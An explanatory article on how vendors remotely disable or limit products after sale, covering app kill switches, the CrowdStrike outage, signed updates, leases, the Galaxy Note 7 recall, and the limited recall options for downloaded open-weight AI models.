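# Remotely disabling or limiting products after sale, and whether it can be done to AI models run locally

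## What it means to disable a device remotely

Remotely disabling a device means acting from a distance to stop it, or one of its functions, from working after it has left the vendor's hands. Vendors have done this to phones, e-readers, home hubs and cars, for reasons ranging from battery fires to late loan payments. Remote disablement depends on a lasting connection between product and vendor, which most goods have never had. In *Smart Device Makers’ Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (November 2024), staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, contrasted unconnected products, which last until they physically fail, with connected ones, which may lose functions or stop working altogether once their makers end software updates.

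An early public case concerned the iPhone. In August 2008, a month after Apple's App Store opened, users had already downloaded more than 60 million programs, according to Elmer-DeWitt (2008), in *Steve Jobs*. Consumerist's *Jobs Confirms iPhone 'Kill Switch'* (2008) reported that a developer then discovered the phone could quietly check a blacklist on Apple's servers and disable any listed application the owner had installed. ITPro's *iPhone has hidden 'kill switch'* added that the list was empty at the time. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, confirmed the capability to the Wall Street Journal. He argued that Apple might mistakenly let through a malicious program, such as one that stole personal data, and that "we would be irresponsible not to have a lever like that to pull".

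Techdirt's *Is The iPhone App Kill Switch Really Such A Surprise?* (2008) mocked Jobs's claim that lacking a kill switch would be "irresponsible", since that would make every other platform irresponsible too, and attributed the switch to his wish for control. Other platforms' lack of a switch doesn't show that nobody needed one. But Jobs's defence only justified removing malicious programs, while the technology let Apple remove any program.

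Around the same time, Apple removed a program called I Am Rich from its store. It cost $999.99 and only displayed a picture of a ruby, and a spokeswoman called the removal a "judgment call". Withdrawing a product from sale prevents new purchases, but disabling the copies already on people's phones takes something like the blacklist.

In ordinary speech, "bricking" a device means leaving it permanently dead. *Regulation through “bricking”* (Tusikov, 2019) narrows the term to a manufacturer's deliberate use of software to impair a product. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) uses a broader term, "remote interference", for any over-the-air update that alters or deactivates a physical device. This includes improvements, such as the 2018 update with which Tesla shortened the Model 3's stopping distance by nineteen feet. The broader term is useful because a vendor who can fix a product remotely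 can generally also impair it.

### What the owner loses

A vendor that deletes content removes a book, a film or a program but leaves the device working. Amazon deleted Kindle books in 2009, and Techdirt noted in July 2026 that Sony has removed purchases from customers' accounts when licensing agreements expired. The vendor can usually restore the file if it still has the right to supply it. Apple's blacklist is another example, although press accounts differ on whether it would have erased a program or only stopped it from running. The difference matters to an owner who wants a program back after Apple has blacklisted it by mistake.

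Removing a feature takes away one thing the device does. For example, a thermostat might still heat the house, but its owner can no longer adjust it from a phone. Limiting performance keeps every function but makes the device slower or weaker. Italy's competition authority fined Apple and Samsung in 2018 for slowing their phones through software. Both are forms of forced degradation, which means reducing what a product can do, such as its charge, speed or features, without the owner's free choice. Forced degradation is often easy to undo because the hardware is intact and the limit is only a setting. Tusikov recounts that when Hurricane Irma approached Florida in 2017, Tesla remotely raised the battery capacity of cars there so their owners could drive farther without recharging. The extra capacity lapsed several weeks later unless the owner paid for it.

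Some devices work only with the help of the vendor's servers. A vendor can disable such a device without sending it anything by ending the service, as Google's sister company Nest did to the Revolv home hub in 2016. The hardware is undamaged but of little use unless somebody runs a compatible service. A device can also decline gradually after the vendor ends software support, as Fitbit did in June 2018 for the Pebble smart watch, which it had acquired in December 2016. A connected device without security updates tends to become unsafe before it becomes useless.

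Disabling the whole device is the most severe act, and whether the owner can get it working again depends on how the vendor disabled it. Some car lenders install a starter-interrupt device, which blocks the ignition on command, and a lender can release it once the borrower pays. A device whose software no longer starts is harder to restore because it can't receive a software fix. Chen (2026) reports in *Philips offers free replacements after update bricked smart lighting hubs* that Philips offered the replacements after a faulty update disabled some of its hubs, and that a newer update was meant to prevent the same failure in others. Dent (2026) reports in *Eight Sleep is replacing older smart bed hubs* that Eight Sleep, which makes smart mattress covers, was also replacing hardware that had stopped working.

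### Why the purpose changes the verdict

A vendor may send a command that prevents a machine from starting because it wants to contain a danger, enforce a right or a payment, or save itself money. People judge the same command very differently depending on the vendor's reason.

Remotely disabling a product is easiest to defend when the product is dangerous. Tusikov, who is generally critical of bricking, accepts it for dangerously defective products because it is fast and recalls rarely bring everything back. Samsung used it on the Galaxy Note 7, a phone that could catch fire, only after a recall had recovered more than 90 percent of the affected phones. The owner of such a phone loses something valuable, but everyone nearby shares the risk of fire, so the decision can't rest on the owner's wishes alone.

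A missed payment does not make a device dangerous to run, but disabling the device may put people at risk. Crootof cites reports of parents who could not take a child to the emergency room because their car had been disabled, and of cars that lenders disabled while they idled in an intersection. Switching a car off remotely is cheaper for lenders than towing it and avoids confrontations in driveways, and the savings may let them lend to people they would otherwise refuse. But the expense of repossession also protected borrowers, because it usually led lenders to wait until two or more monthly payments had been missed. Lenders who can disable a car remotely can act within days. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued in *Being Connected Shouldn’t Mean Being Controlled* that disabling a car so early arguably violates state laws against repossession before default, and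 that being able to turn off a car does not give a lender the right to do so.

Saving the vendor money is the hardest purpose to defend. The owner has paid and broken no rule, the product endangers nobody, and only the vendor gains. In the past, a discontinued product went on working. Still, servers cost money and no vendor can promise to run them forever, so the stronger complaint is that buyers can't plan for an end date they weren't told about when they paid. According to Mondaq's summary, *FTC staff paper finds that most surveyed smart products fail to disclose*, FTC staff looked at 184 connected products and found that just under 89 percent of the product web pages did not disclose how long software support would last.

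Licence agreements are little help in telling these cases apart. In its 2018 terms, Fitbit reserved the right to remove or disable access to its service "at any time and without notice, and at our sole discretion", which applies whether the reason is a fire hazard or a budget cut. A company may also have more than one motive, since slowing a phone may both protect an ageing battery and encourage the owner to buy a new phone.

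### One fault in many copies

A company that runs a program on its own servers can correct it once for every user. When people install the program on their own machines, any failure happens there, and somebody has to reach each machine to fix it.

The security company CrowdStrike accidentally disabled millions of Windows computers remotely on 19 July 2024. It sent a new configuration file to its Falcon sensor, a program that monitors Windows computers for attacks. The sensor expected 20 input fields but the file supplied 21, so the sensor tried to read memory outside its bounds and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Only machines that were online during that time received it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024)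 estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines.

The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the file. Many of the others crashed again before they could download the good version, and CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) offered a separate workaround for them. Repairs were done by hand at first, and Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers and experts to help customers. CrowdStrike introduced automated techniques on 22 July. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 percent of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, compared with the week before the crash. Those percentages probably overstate the recovery because they count all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed. The share of crashed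 machines still down on 24 July may have been well above three percent.

CrowdStrike was working under good conditions, because it had a working channel to its customers and they badly wanted the repair. Someone who sends a disabling command has the same difficulty reaching every device, with less cooperation from owners. Computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes didn't receive the bad file, and a device that is off, offline or behind a block won't receive a disabling command either. The residual fleet is the units still working after a recall or command has had its effect, some by chance and some because their owners want to keep them.

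The sender also cannot recall a command from devices that have already executed it. TechSpot's *Samsung confirms faulty update bricked its smart refrigerators, promises an emergency fix* reported that Samsung accidentally released a test version of its refrigerator software in South Korea in September 2026. The company stopped distributing it, but refrigerators that had installed it had already lost power, and owners threw out the food they had bought for the Chuseok holiday.

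### Models on the owner's own machine

Suppose a country doctor wants a computer to summarise patients' letters, but the letters must not leave the building and the internet connection is poor. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists both among the reasons for running AI on one's own hardware. So the doctor downloads to a laptop a large file containing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model produces. The file does nothing by itself. A separate program, the runtime, loads the weights and computes each answer, much as a media player plays a video file.

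This is a local model because its weights are stored and run on the doctor's own laptop. It is also an open-weight model because anyone may download, copy and run the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines "open-weight" more strictly, requiring the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces the model can process), a full description of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. Not every model is both local and open-weight. A phone maker can build a model into its phones without publishing the weights, which makes the model local but closed. A company can also run an open-weight model on its servers and sell access to customers who have no copy of it.

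Suppose the developer learns that the doctor's model gives dangerous advice about doses. If the developer hosted the model, it could monitor use, revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot guarantee that users will adopt it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there is no way to roll back all existing copies. Safety tools released with the weights help little, because anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). These limits apply to capable models too, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than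 a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

The developer therefore has less remote access to its product than CrowdStrike had. Falcon sensors routinely downloaded new files from CrowdStrike, whereas a file of weights does not download anything. The doctor can give a colleague a copy on a memory stick, and it will work just as well without the developer knowing that it exists. However, running the weights requires a runtime and a chip, and the companies that supply those may have a connection to the laptop that the model's developer lacks.

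### What an order to disable has to settle

Anyone who orders a remote disablement, or has to judge one afterwards, should first estimate how many units it can reach. That depends on how many are connected, how many will accept the command, and how many owners will try to avoid it. For a downloaded model, there may be no list of copies to count.

A successful command may still leave some of the danger in place. Disabling a program that steals personal data stops the theft but doesn't recover data already stolen. A person who loses one AI model can load another of similar ability, so disabling every copy of the first may achieve very little.

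The command will also break things outside the device. A home hub may link door locks, lights, thermostats and carbon monoxide detectors, and Tusikov warns that people who rely on alarms or heating controls could be injured or killed if a company disables them. Whoever gives the order therefore needs to know what depends on the device, but the vendor often can't tell from its own records.

The last difference is the authority behind the action. Samsung acted on the Note 7 alongside a formal recall by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, whereas Jobs in 2008 could cite only Apple's own sense of responsibility. Authority can also come from a court. TiVo, which introduced the first digital video recorder, sued the satellite television company EchoStar for patent infringement in 2004, and two years later a Texas court ordered EchoStar to disable recorders that its customers already owned.

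## How a disabling command reaches a device and takes effect

A court can order a company to disable recorders in its customers' living rooms. To comply, the company has to work out which units the order covers, get a command to each of them, and give the device a way to tell that command from a forgery. The device then has to carry out the command and stay disabled even if its owner tries to reinstall the older software. The company also needs to check whether the units were actually disabled. The process fails for some units at every step, and those units keep working.

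### Finding the units and reaching them

The first programs that Google deleted from people's phones were harmless. In 2010 Jon Oberheide, a security researcher, put a program on Android Market, then Google's app store. It posed as a preview of a *Twilight* film and displayed a picture, but it also regularly contacted his server for new code to run. An attacker could use such a program to get onto many phones, wait for someone to discover a flaw in Android, and take over the phones before they received the fix.

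Oberheide's *Remote Kill and Install on Google Android* (2010) reports that about 200 people downloaded the preview in its first 24 hours, before bad reviews slowed downloads. Google asked him to withdraw his programs from the Market, and he did. Later that day, his own phone showed notices that Google had removed them remotely. In *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature* (2010), Cannings, Android's security lead, wrote that most users had already uninstalled the two programs and that Google had removed the remaining copies. He did not say how many phones were involved. DV Hardware's *Google can remotely delete Android applications* (2010) repeated CNET's figure of a couple of hundred, which may be closer to the number of downloads than to the number of remaining copies.

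Google could remotely delete programs from Android phones because every phone kept a connection to Google's servers open and restored it whenever the phone moved between networks. When an owner pressed Install in the Market, Google's servers sent a message called INSTALL_ASSET over this connection, and the phone downloaded the program. Another message, REMOVE_ASSET, used the same connection to make the phone delete a program, so Google didn't need a separate channel for emergencies. REMOVE_ASSET is a push command, an instruction sent to devices to stop something.

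Google also needed to know which phones had the programs, and the Market kept a record of what it had installed. In LinuxInsider's *Google Remote-Detonates Dirty Apps, Promises to Do Better*, Dave Marcus of the security company McAfee pointed out that a remote kill switch implies an ability to track users, which raises privacy concerns. To be able to disable one faulty batch years after selling it, a vendor has to keep track of those units all that time, including the ones that get new owners.

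### Proving that the command is genuine

An attacker would find such a channel just as useful. Oberheide warned that someone who intercepted a phone's connection to Google might forge an install message and put a malicious program on the phone, and that someone who broke into Google's servers could do much wider damage. A simpler attack appeared in March 2011, when Symantec researchers found a doctored copy of Google's tool for cleaning infected phones in a Chinese app marketplace, within days of the tool's release. According to Dark Reading's *Phony Google Android Market Security Tool Spreads More Malware* (2011), the copy appeared to make phones send text messages.

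The usual defence is a digital signature. The vendor uses a secret key to compute a signature from a file's contents. Each device holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. If anyone changes the file, the check fails. A signed update is software that carries such a signature, which the device checks before installing the software. A vendor can send a disabling command as a signed update, for example one that limits how far a battery will charge.

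A signature proves only that the vendor approved the file at some point, not that the vendor still wants it on this device today. Apple therefore approves each installation separately. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, the device sends Apple's server a fingerprint of every component it is about to install, along with its unique chip number and a nonce (a random number used only once). The server checks the fingerprints against the versions Apple currently permits, adds the chip number and signs the result. Because the approval contains the chip number, nobody can transfer it to another device, and the nonce helps prevent anyone from saving the approval and reusing it later.

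A disabling command needs similar protection. Otherwise somebody could record the command meant for one faulty unit and send it to a working one, or resend it to the same unit after a repair. The drawback of Apple's method is that a device needs a network connection to Apple to install any update, so a device that stays offline never receives the disabling software either.

### Making the device obey

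The owner can try to remove the software that limits the device, but secure boot makes this difficult. When the device starts, code built into the chip checks the next piece of software before handing over control, that piece checks the one after it, and so on until the operating system is running.

The Android Open Source Project's *Use Verified Boot* explains how an Android phone checks its system software for changes. For each small part of the system, the phone computes a hash, a short value that changes if the data changes, and compares it with a value that carries a trusted signature. If the two differ, Android won't load. The phone checks larger parts piece by piece as it reads them, and if it finds an error, it restarts and warns the owner that the system is corrupt. So if an owner deletes the code that limits the battery, the phone won't start or won't work properly.

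Owners can get around this on some phones, where the maker lets them unlock the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The phone will then run software that the maker hasn't signed. Android Open Source Project's *9.10. Device Integrity*, part of Android's rules for manufacturers, requires the phone to ask for physical confirmation before it unlocks. This makes it hard for malware to unlock a phone unnoticed, but an owner who wants to escape a disabling update can give the confirmation.

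A device may also carry out a command that turns out to be too narrow. On 1 March 2011 Google learned about malware called DroidDream, hidden in more than 50 programs on Android Market. A Google spokesperson told LinuxInsider that about 260,000 people had downloaded one of them. The malware did nothing until the owner opened the program, and Google didn't know how many people had done so. On 5 March, *An Update on Android Market Security* (Cannings, 2011) announced that Google was removing the programs remotely.

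That wasn't enough to clean the phones. DroidDream used flaws in Android to gain full control of a phone and installed a hidden downloader among the system's own files. McAfee's *Google Tool Cleans Up Mobile Malware ‘Dream’* explains that the Market had no record of the downloader, so the removal command couldn't remove it. Google therefore sent the affected phones the Android Market Security Tool, a program with deeper access than ordinary Android programs. The tool deleted the downloader and a hidden command that would have let attackers regain control, and it restored some security settings. It also carried a list of 58 packages to delete in case the removal command had failed.

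But the tool didn't repair the flaws that DroidDream had used. Android 2.2.2 already had fixes for them, while phones on older versions needed an update from their manufacturers, which Google could not supply alone. A phone could therefore be free of malware after the clean-up and still be vulnerable to the next program that used the same flaws.

### Keeping the old software out

An owner who dislikes a disabling update can try to reinstall the previous version, which still has a valid signature. Rollback protection prevents this. In the Android Open Source Project's description, each system image contains a number that rises as developers fix security flaws. The phone records the latest number in tamper-evident storage and will not start any system with a lower number. Apple can stop signing the old version, and its server then rejects requests to install it. Android's check works offline,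 while Apple's method lets the company block future installations of a version without first contacting any devices.

Neither method affects an owner who never installs the disabling update. Their phone has recorded only the old version's number, so it keeps starting the old software. Rollback protection can also hurt owners when an update is faulty, because the phone may refuse to return to the previous version, leaving them to wait for a newer one.

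### Blocking a phone from outside

A vendor can ask mobile networks to block a phone, which doesn't depend on the phone carrying out a command. Every mobile phone has an International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI), a number that identifies the individual device. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, runs a registry with a Block List of phones that networks should block. According to GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026), approved manufacturers, insurers and operators can add numbers to the list, and participating operators download the changes and block those phones on their own networks. Changing the SIM card doesn't lift the block, because the IMEI belongs to the phone.

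Most entries concern lost or stolen phones, but another code covers "Faulty or Broken" phones, and the contributor can cancel it only with the matching code for "Repaired". One record can cover up to 500 consecutive numbers, so listing a million phones takes at least 2,000 records. If a single number in a range causes an error, the registry rejects the whole record, which could leave hundreds of phones off the list. A contributor can't remove another contributor's entry, so an owner whose phone is listed by mistake depends on whoever listed it to remove it.

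The Block List is a revocation list, a list of credentials that are no longer valid. Such a list works only if somebody fetches it and acts on it. GSMA's *Mobile Device Theft* (2025) reports that only about 130 of roughly 800 mobile operators take part in the registry, and that some of these operators block phones stolen in certain countries but not in others. People also get around national lists by swapping a blocked phone with someone in a country that doesn't block it. Others have reprogrammed the phone's IMEI, though manufacturers have spent two decades making this harder.

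A phone blocked by mobile networks still charges and works on Wi-Fi. Blocking is therefore more useful against theft than against a fire risk. It makes a stolen phone less valuable to a thief, but when New Zealand's networks blocked the Samsung Galaxy Note 7 in 2016 because its battery could catch fire, they could only give owners a reason to stop using the phone.

### Confirming the result and counting what is left

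When Google's clean-up tool finished, it reported to Google that the phone was clean and then uninstalled itself. Google emailed the owner to confirm. Vendors can use such reports to count successes, but a device that doesn't report is harder to interpret because it may be broken, switched off, or in daily use by someone who has blocked the command.

The vendor can still estimate the size of the residual fleet:

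residual fleet = units sold × (1 − share returned) × (1 − share reached × share that obeys)

Suppose a company sold 1,000,000 units and customers returned 90 percent of them, leaving 100,000 with customers. The disabling command reaches 80 percent of those, or 80,000 units, and works on 95 percent of the units it reaches, or 76,000. The other 24,000 units still work, 20,000 because they never received the command and 4,000 because it had no effect on them.

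In this example, the company would gain little by making the command work on every unit that received it, because 20,000 units would still be working. Reaching 90 percent of the units instead of 80 would leave 14,500 working, and raising returns from 90 to 95 percent would leave 12,000.

The estimate depends on the share of unreturned units that the command reaches. Those units probably aren't typical, since an owner who ignored months of recall notices may also keep the device offline. If the company takes the 80 percent from its records of all units sold, but the command reaches only half of the unreturned ones, the residual fleet is 52,500, more than twice the estimate. The company can shrink that fleet by sending the command repeatedly, because some devices will come back online.

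### Push commands and leases

Most of the 24,000 units are still working because a push command does nothing to a device that doesn't receive it. Engineers call a device that waits for such a command fail-open, meaning that it keeps working when it loses contact with the vendor. A vendor can instead use a lease, which is a permission to run that expires unless the vendor renews it. The vendor disables a device by not renewing its lease, so no message has to reach the device. A device on a lease is fail-closed, meaning that if it loses contact with the vendor, it stops when the lease runs out.

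Gray and Cheriton introduced leases to computing in *Leases* (1989) so that workstations could keep local copies of files without using outdated ones. The server gave each workstation a lease on a file, and before changing the file it had to get approval from every workstation that held a lease on it. If it couldn't reach a workstation, it waited for that workstation's lease to expire. They found that a 10-second lease cut the checking traffic to a tenth of what it was without leases, and that longer leases added little. Short leases also meant that a crashed workstation delayed the others for only a few seconds.

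For a product in someone's home, the lease would last days rather than seconds. A device might have a 30-day lease that it renews on day 15, receiving a fresh 30 days each time. If the vendor decides to revoke the lease, a connected device will keep working for another 15 to 30 days, depending on when it last renewed. If the vendor's servers fail instead, every connected device has at least 15 days left in which to keep trying to renew, so an outage shorter than that won't interrupt any connected user.

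The same calculation applies to any lease. After revocation, a connected device keeps running for at least the term minus the renewal interval, and at most the full term. That minimum is also the longest vendor outage that every connected device can keep working through.

| Lease term | Renewal after | Runs on after revocation | Outage that every connected device survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 day | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
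| 30 days | 15 days | 15 to 30 days | 15 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 29 to 30 days | 29 days |
| 180 days | 7 days | 173 to 180 days | 173 days |

A vendor that shortens the lease to two days can contain a hazard much faster, but it will also stop more devices by accident. If its servers fail for three days, every device on a two-day lease stops, while no connected device on a 30-day lease does. A lease can also run out while the owner is offline. Someone who takes a device on a three-week sea voyage may have only 15 days left on a 30-day lease when the ship sails. Renewing the lease every day would leave at least 29 days at departure, but a revoked device would then nearly always run for the full 30.

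Microsoft chose the 180-day lease in the table for Windows computers that an organisation activates through its own server. According to Microsoft's *KMS Activation Timing and Discovery for Volume Activation*, these computers try to renew every seven days, and each success restarts the 180 days. A cut-off that can take 180 days may be fine for licensing, where the delay costs some revenue, but it would be far too slow for a fire hazard.

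Microsoft's office programs normally have to connect to the internet at least once every 30 days. Some customers had employees who were offline for months at a time, so Microsoft introduced an extended version that allows 180 days. Microsoft says this version warns the user when 15 days remain, which gives a legitimate user time to find a connection before the program stops accepting the licence.

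Websites, by contrast, are moving towards shorter leases. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and a thief who steals the certificate's secret key can pose as the site. The traditional remedy is to revoke the certificate, but browsers and other programs don't reliably find out. McPherrin (2026) explains in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that many of them remain exposed until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate provider, therefore began offering all its users six-day certificates, which last 160 hours, in January 2026. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, decided to leave the addresses for checking revocation out of these certificates.

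The short-lived certificates remain optional, because a site that hasn't automated its renewals could easily miss one and go down. But the maximum lifetime for certificates in general is falling too. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says that industry rules will limit it to 47 days from March 2029. This is good evidence that revocation lists work badly at scale and that leases are a practical replacement. It is weaker evidence about consumer products, because a website is nearly always online and its operator wants the renewal to succeed.

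A lease would have helped the company that still had 24,000 units working. If 95 percent of the unreturned units stopped at the expiry date, whether or not a message could reach them, only 5,000 would be running after 30 days. The company could also send a push command on the first day to stop the connected units at once, and rely on the lease to stop the rest.

The 5,000 would be harder to deal with. Gray and Cheriton designed their leases to handle machines that crash or lose contact, not owners who cheat. An owner might set the device's clock back so that the lease never seems to expire, or remove the code that checks the lease. A lease on a consumer device therefore needs a clock that the owner can't change and secure boot to protect that code. The vendor also has to build the lease in before the sale, because an update that adds one later won't reach devices that are offline.

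## Containing a fire hazard in stages: the Galaxy Note 7

Samsung hadn't built a lease into the Galaxy Note 7, so the phones would keep working unless it intervened. After their batteries began catching fire in 2016, Samsung recalled the phones twice and, over about four months, restricted the ones that owners kept. It first limited how far the battery would charge, then arranged for mobile networks in some countries to cut the phones off, and finally released an update in the United States that stopped them from charging at all.

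### Two recalls in four weeks

The Note 7 went on sale on 19 August 2016, and owners soon reported fires. On 2 September, Samsung announced a voluntary recall of the 2.5 million phones it had shipped (Pressman, *Here's How Samsung Will Disable Unreturned Galaxy Note 7 Devices*, 2016). Samsung had traced the fires to batteries from one of its two suppliers (Humrick, *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires*, 2017). It planned to replace the recalled phones with Note 7s that used the other supplier's battery.

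The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a formal recall of about 1 million phones on 15 September. CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2016) cites 92 US reports of overheating batteries, including 26 reports of burns and 55 of property damage, some of it from fires in cars and a garage. The agency told owners to switch the phone off immediately. Owners could choose a refund, a different phone, or a new Note 7 with a different battery. The new Note 7s showed a green battery icon to distinguish them from the recalled phones.

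Fortune (2016) reported that by 27 September Samsung had recovered more than 60 percent of the recalled phones in South Korea and the United States. But some of the replacement phones caught fire too. US carriers stopped handing out the Note 7 as a replacement, and the CPSC's chairman praised them for doing so (Kaye, 2016, *Press Statement From Chairman Elliot F. Kaye Regarding CPSC's Investigation*). Samsung stopped making, selling and exchanging the phone on 10 October and permanently discontinued it the next day.

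The second US recall, on 13 October, covered all 1.9 million Note 7s, including any with a green battery icon (CPSC, *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents*, 2016). Samsung had told owners that the icon meant their phone was safe, but now had to tell them to switch it off.

The October notice counted 96 reports of overheating, including 23 new since September, 13 reports of burns and 47 of property damage. These totals don't match the earlier ones, since the 92 earlier reports and 23 new ones would make 115, and the numbers of burn and property damage reports fell. The CPSC didn't explain the discrepancy in the notice. Samsung may have dropped reports that turned out to be duplicates or mistakes, but the counts are best treated as approximate.

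The 96 reports from 1.9 million phones amount to a failure rate of about one in 20,000. Nadim Maluf, chief executive of the battery software company Qnovo, gave a similar figure of under 50 per million in Electronic Design's *Damage Control* (2017). *Looking Deeper into the Galaxy (Note 7)* (Loveridge, Remy and colleagues, 2018) puts the usual rate for lithium-ion batteries at one in 10 million. It also cites laptop batteries that failed at a rate of one in 200,000, which was enough to trigger a recall of almost six million packs in 2006. The Note 7's failure rate was about ten times that of those laptop batteries, but any one owner could still expect the phone to work normally, which may be part of the reason some people kept it.

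### Tightening the restrictions

Samsung announced its first charging limit two days before the CPSC's September recall. Fortune (2016) reported on 13 September that Samsung would release the update in South Korea the following week. Weiss (2016) reported in *Samsung to Limit Note7 Battery Charges to 60% as Recall Continues* that the update would limit batteries to 60 percent of a full charge and was meant to prevent more fires.

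Samsung next sent the same limit to phones in Europe, where a third of owners still hadn't returned theirs on 25 October, according to Business Insider's *New Zealand mobile carriers are banning Samsung's exploding Note 7 phones*. The limit was meant to make the phones safer and to pressure owners to return them.

In the United States, Samsung announced on 4 November that owners had exchanged nearly 85 percent of the recalled phones. An update would limit battery charging on the rest to 60 percent and show a reminder every time the owner charged the phone, restarted it or turned on the screen. Samsung said the update was meant to "further drive participation" in the refund programme and did not mention preventing fires.

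Samsung used the charging limit both to prevent fires and to persuade owners to give up their phones. To prevent fires, the limit has to be low enough to make the battery safe and should go out as early as possible, whereas a limit meant to persuade owners only has to be annoying. The timing is hard to explain on safety grounds, because Samsung had planned the limit for South Korea in mid-September, yet US owners could still charge their phones fully until November. Samsung may have worried that owners would treat a limited phone as repaired and keep it, and carriers may also have needed time to approve the update.

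New Zealand's mobile networks went further and blocked every Note 7 by its IMEI from 18 November. In *Samsung Note 7 Blacklisted by Telecommunications Industry*, the chief executive of the New Zealand Telecommunications Forum, the carriers' trade body, said providers had already tried many times to reach the remaining owners. The phones still worked on Wi-Fi, according to The Next Web's *Samsung blocks Galaxy Note 7 from New Zealand mobile networks* (2016).

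Australia followed on 15 December. Gizmodo Australia's *Samsung Is Cutting The Galaxy Note7 Off From Australian Mobile Networks* (2016) reported that the block covered Telstra, Optus and Vodafone as well as the smaller companies that use their networks. Samsung had already sent the 60 percent limit to Australian phones in November, according to Foye's *Samsung will kick remaining Galaxy Note7s off network services* (2016).

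Samsung Canada (2016) announced on 7 December that it would limit charging and turn off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth from 12 December, and that the phones would lose mobile service on 15 December, except for 911 emergency calls. It also reminded owners that they could not legally sell a recalled phone or give it away. Owners still had around 4,000 of the roughly 39,000 phones sold, according to Android Central's *Canadians won't be able to use a Note 7 on any network*.

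The last US update was the most severe measure. On 9 December, Samsung announced that owners had returned more than 93 percent of US phones and that an update would stop the rest from charging or working as mobile devices. The update would go out over 30 days, starting on 19 December.

| Date | Country | Measure | What the owner could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | United States | Green battery icon on replacement phones | Everything |
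| September 2016 | South Korea | Charge limited to 60 percent | Use every function, with more frequent charging |
| By early November 2016 | Europe | Charge limited to 60 percent | The same |
| November 2016 | United States | Charge limited to 60 percent, with constant reminders | The same, with interruptions |
| November 2016 | Australia | Charge limited to 60 percent | Use every function, with more frequent charging |
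| 18 November 2016 | New Zealand | Mobile networks blocked | Charge the phone and use Wi-Fi |
| Early December 2016 | Canada | Charge limited to 60 percent | Use every function, with more frequent charging |
| 12 December 2016 | Canada | Wi-Fi and Bluetooth off, charge limited | Use mobile networks for three more days |
| 15 December 2016 | Australia | Mobile networks blocked | Charge to 60 percent and use Wi-Fi |
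| 15 December 2016 | Canada | Mobile networks blocked | Call 911 and use the phone offline |
| 27 December 2016 to 8 January 2017 | United States (four largest carriers) | Charging and mobile use stopped | Almost nothing once the battery ran down |
| January 2017 | United States (Verizon) | Calls diverted to customer service | Call 911 |

### Whether the pressure worked

The US return rate rose from nearly 85 percent on 4 November to over 93 percent on 9 December. If the base is the 1.9 million phones in the October recall, the number not yet returned fell from about 285,000 to 133,000. More than half of the owners who had kept their phones through two recalls gave them up in those five weeks, while Samsung was sending out the limit and the reminders. By 11 January 2017, the company was reporting a return rate of over 96 percent (Zeman, 2017), which leaves about 76,000 phones.

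The limit and the reminders probably helped, but owners had other reasons to return the phone. Samsung offered up to $100 in credit to anyone who switched to another of its phones and $25 to those who took a refund or chose another brand, according to IBTimes UK's *Galaxy Note 7*. The US Federal Aviation Administration had banned the phone from all flights in October, even when switched off, after one caught fire on a Southwest Airlines plane, and airlines had to announce the ban before boarding. Samsung sent the same update to all US owners, so there is no group without it to compare them with.

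Announcing the last update in advance may have mattered as much as sending it. The four largest US carriers distributed it only between 27 December and 8 January, so for most of the time in which returns rose from 93 to 96 percent, many of the remaining phones had not received it. But owners knew their phones would soon stop working. Advance warning prolongs the fire risk by a few days, but it lets some people return the phone while they can still use it to arrange a replacement, and fewer people lose it without notice.

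The recall as a whole drew an unusually high response. In Kaye (2017), *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*, the CPSC's chairman put it at 97 percent and still rising. The agency announces about 400 recalls a year, and he called the response to many of them "frustratingly and dangerously low". Unlike phones, most recalled products can't display a message to their owners. Samsung attributed the high response to its ability to target each phone individually and to the carriers' restrictions. Letters and posters alone probably could not have recovered so many phones.

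### Verizon's refusal

On the day Samsung announced the last update, Verizon, the largest US carrier, refused to send it. The company said that some owners had no other phone and that disabling the one they had would put them at "added risk". It also objected to disabling phones during the holiday travel season, when people might need to reach family or emergency services (Android Authority, 2016).

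Six days later Verizon changed its mind and said it would send the update on 5 January. Fortune (2016) noted that the company didn't explain the change. Verizon (2016) gave the same reason for the delay as it had for the refusal, and again urged owners to stop using the phone immediately.

Verizon had a point, because someone whose car breaks down on a winter night is in more danger with a disabled phone than with one that has a tiny chance of catching fire. But BGR mocked the company for deciding that "the threat of fire is secondary to being stuck without a phone". Owners had known about the danger for three months and could exchange the phone for free and get a credit, while the people sitting next to them had not chosen to take the risk. Holiday travel was also a reason not to wait, since it puts phones into full cars and relatives' houses.

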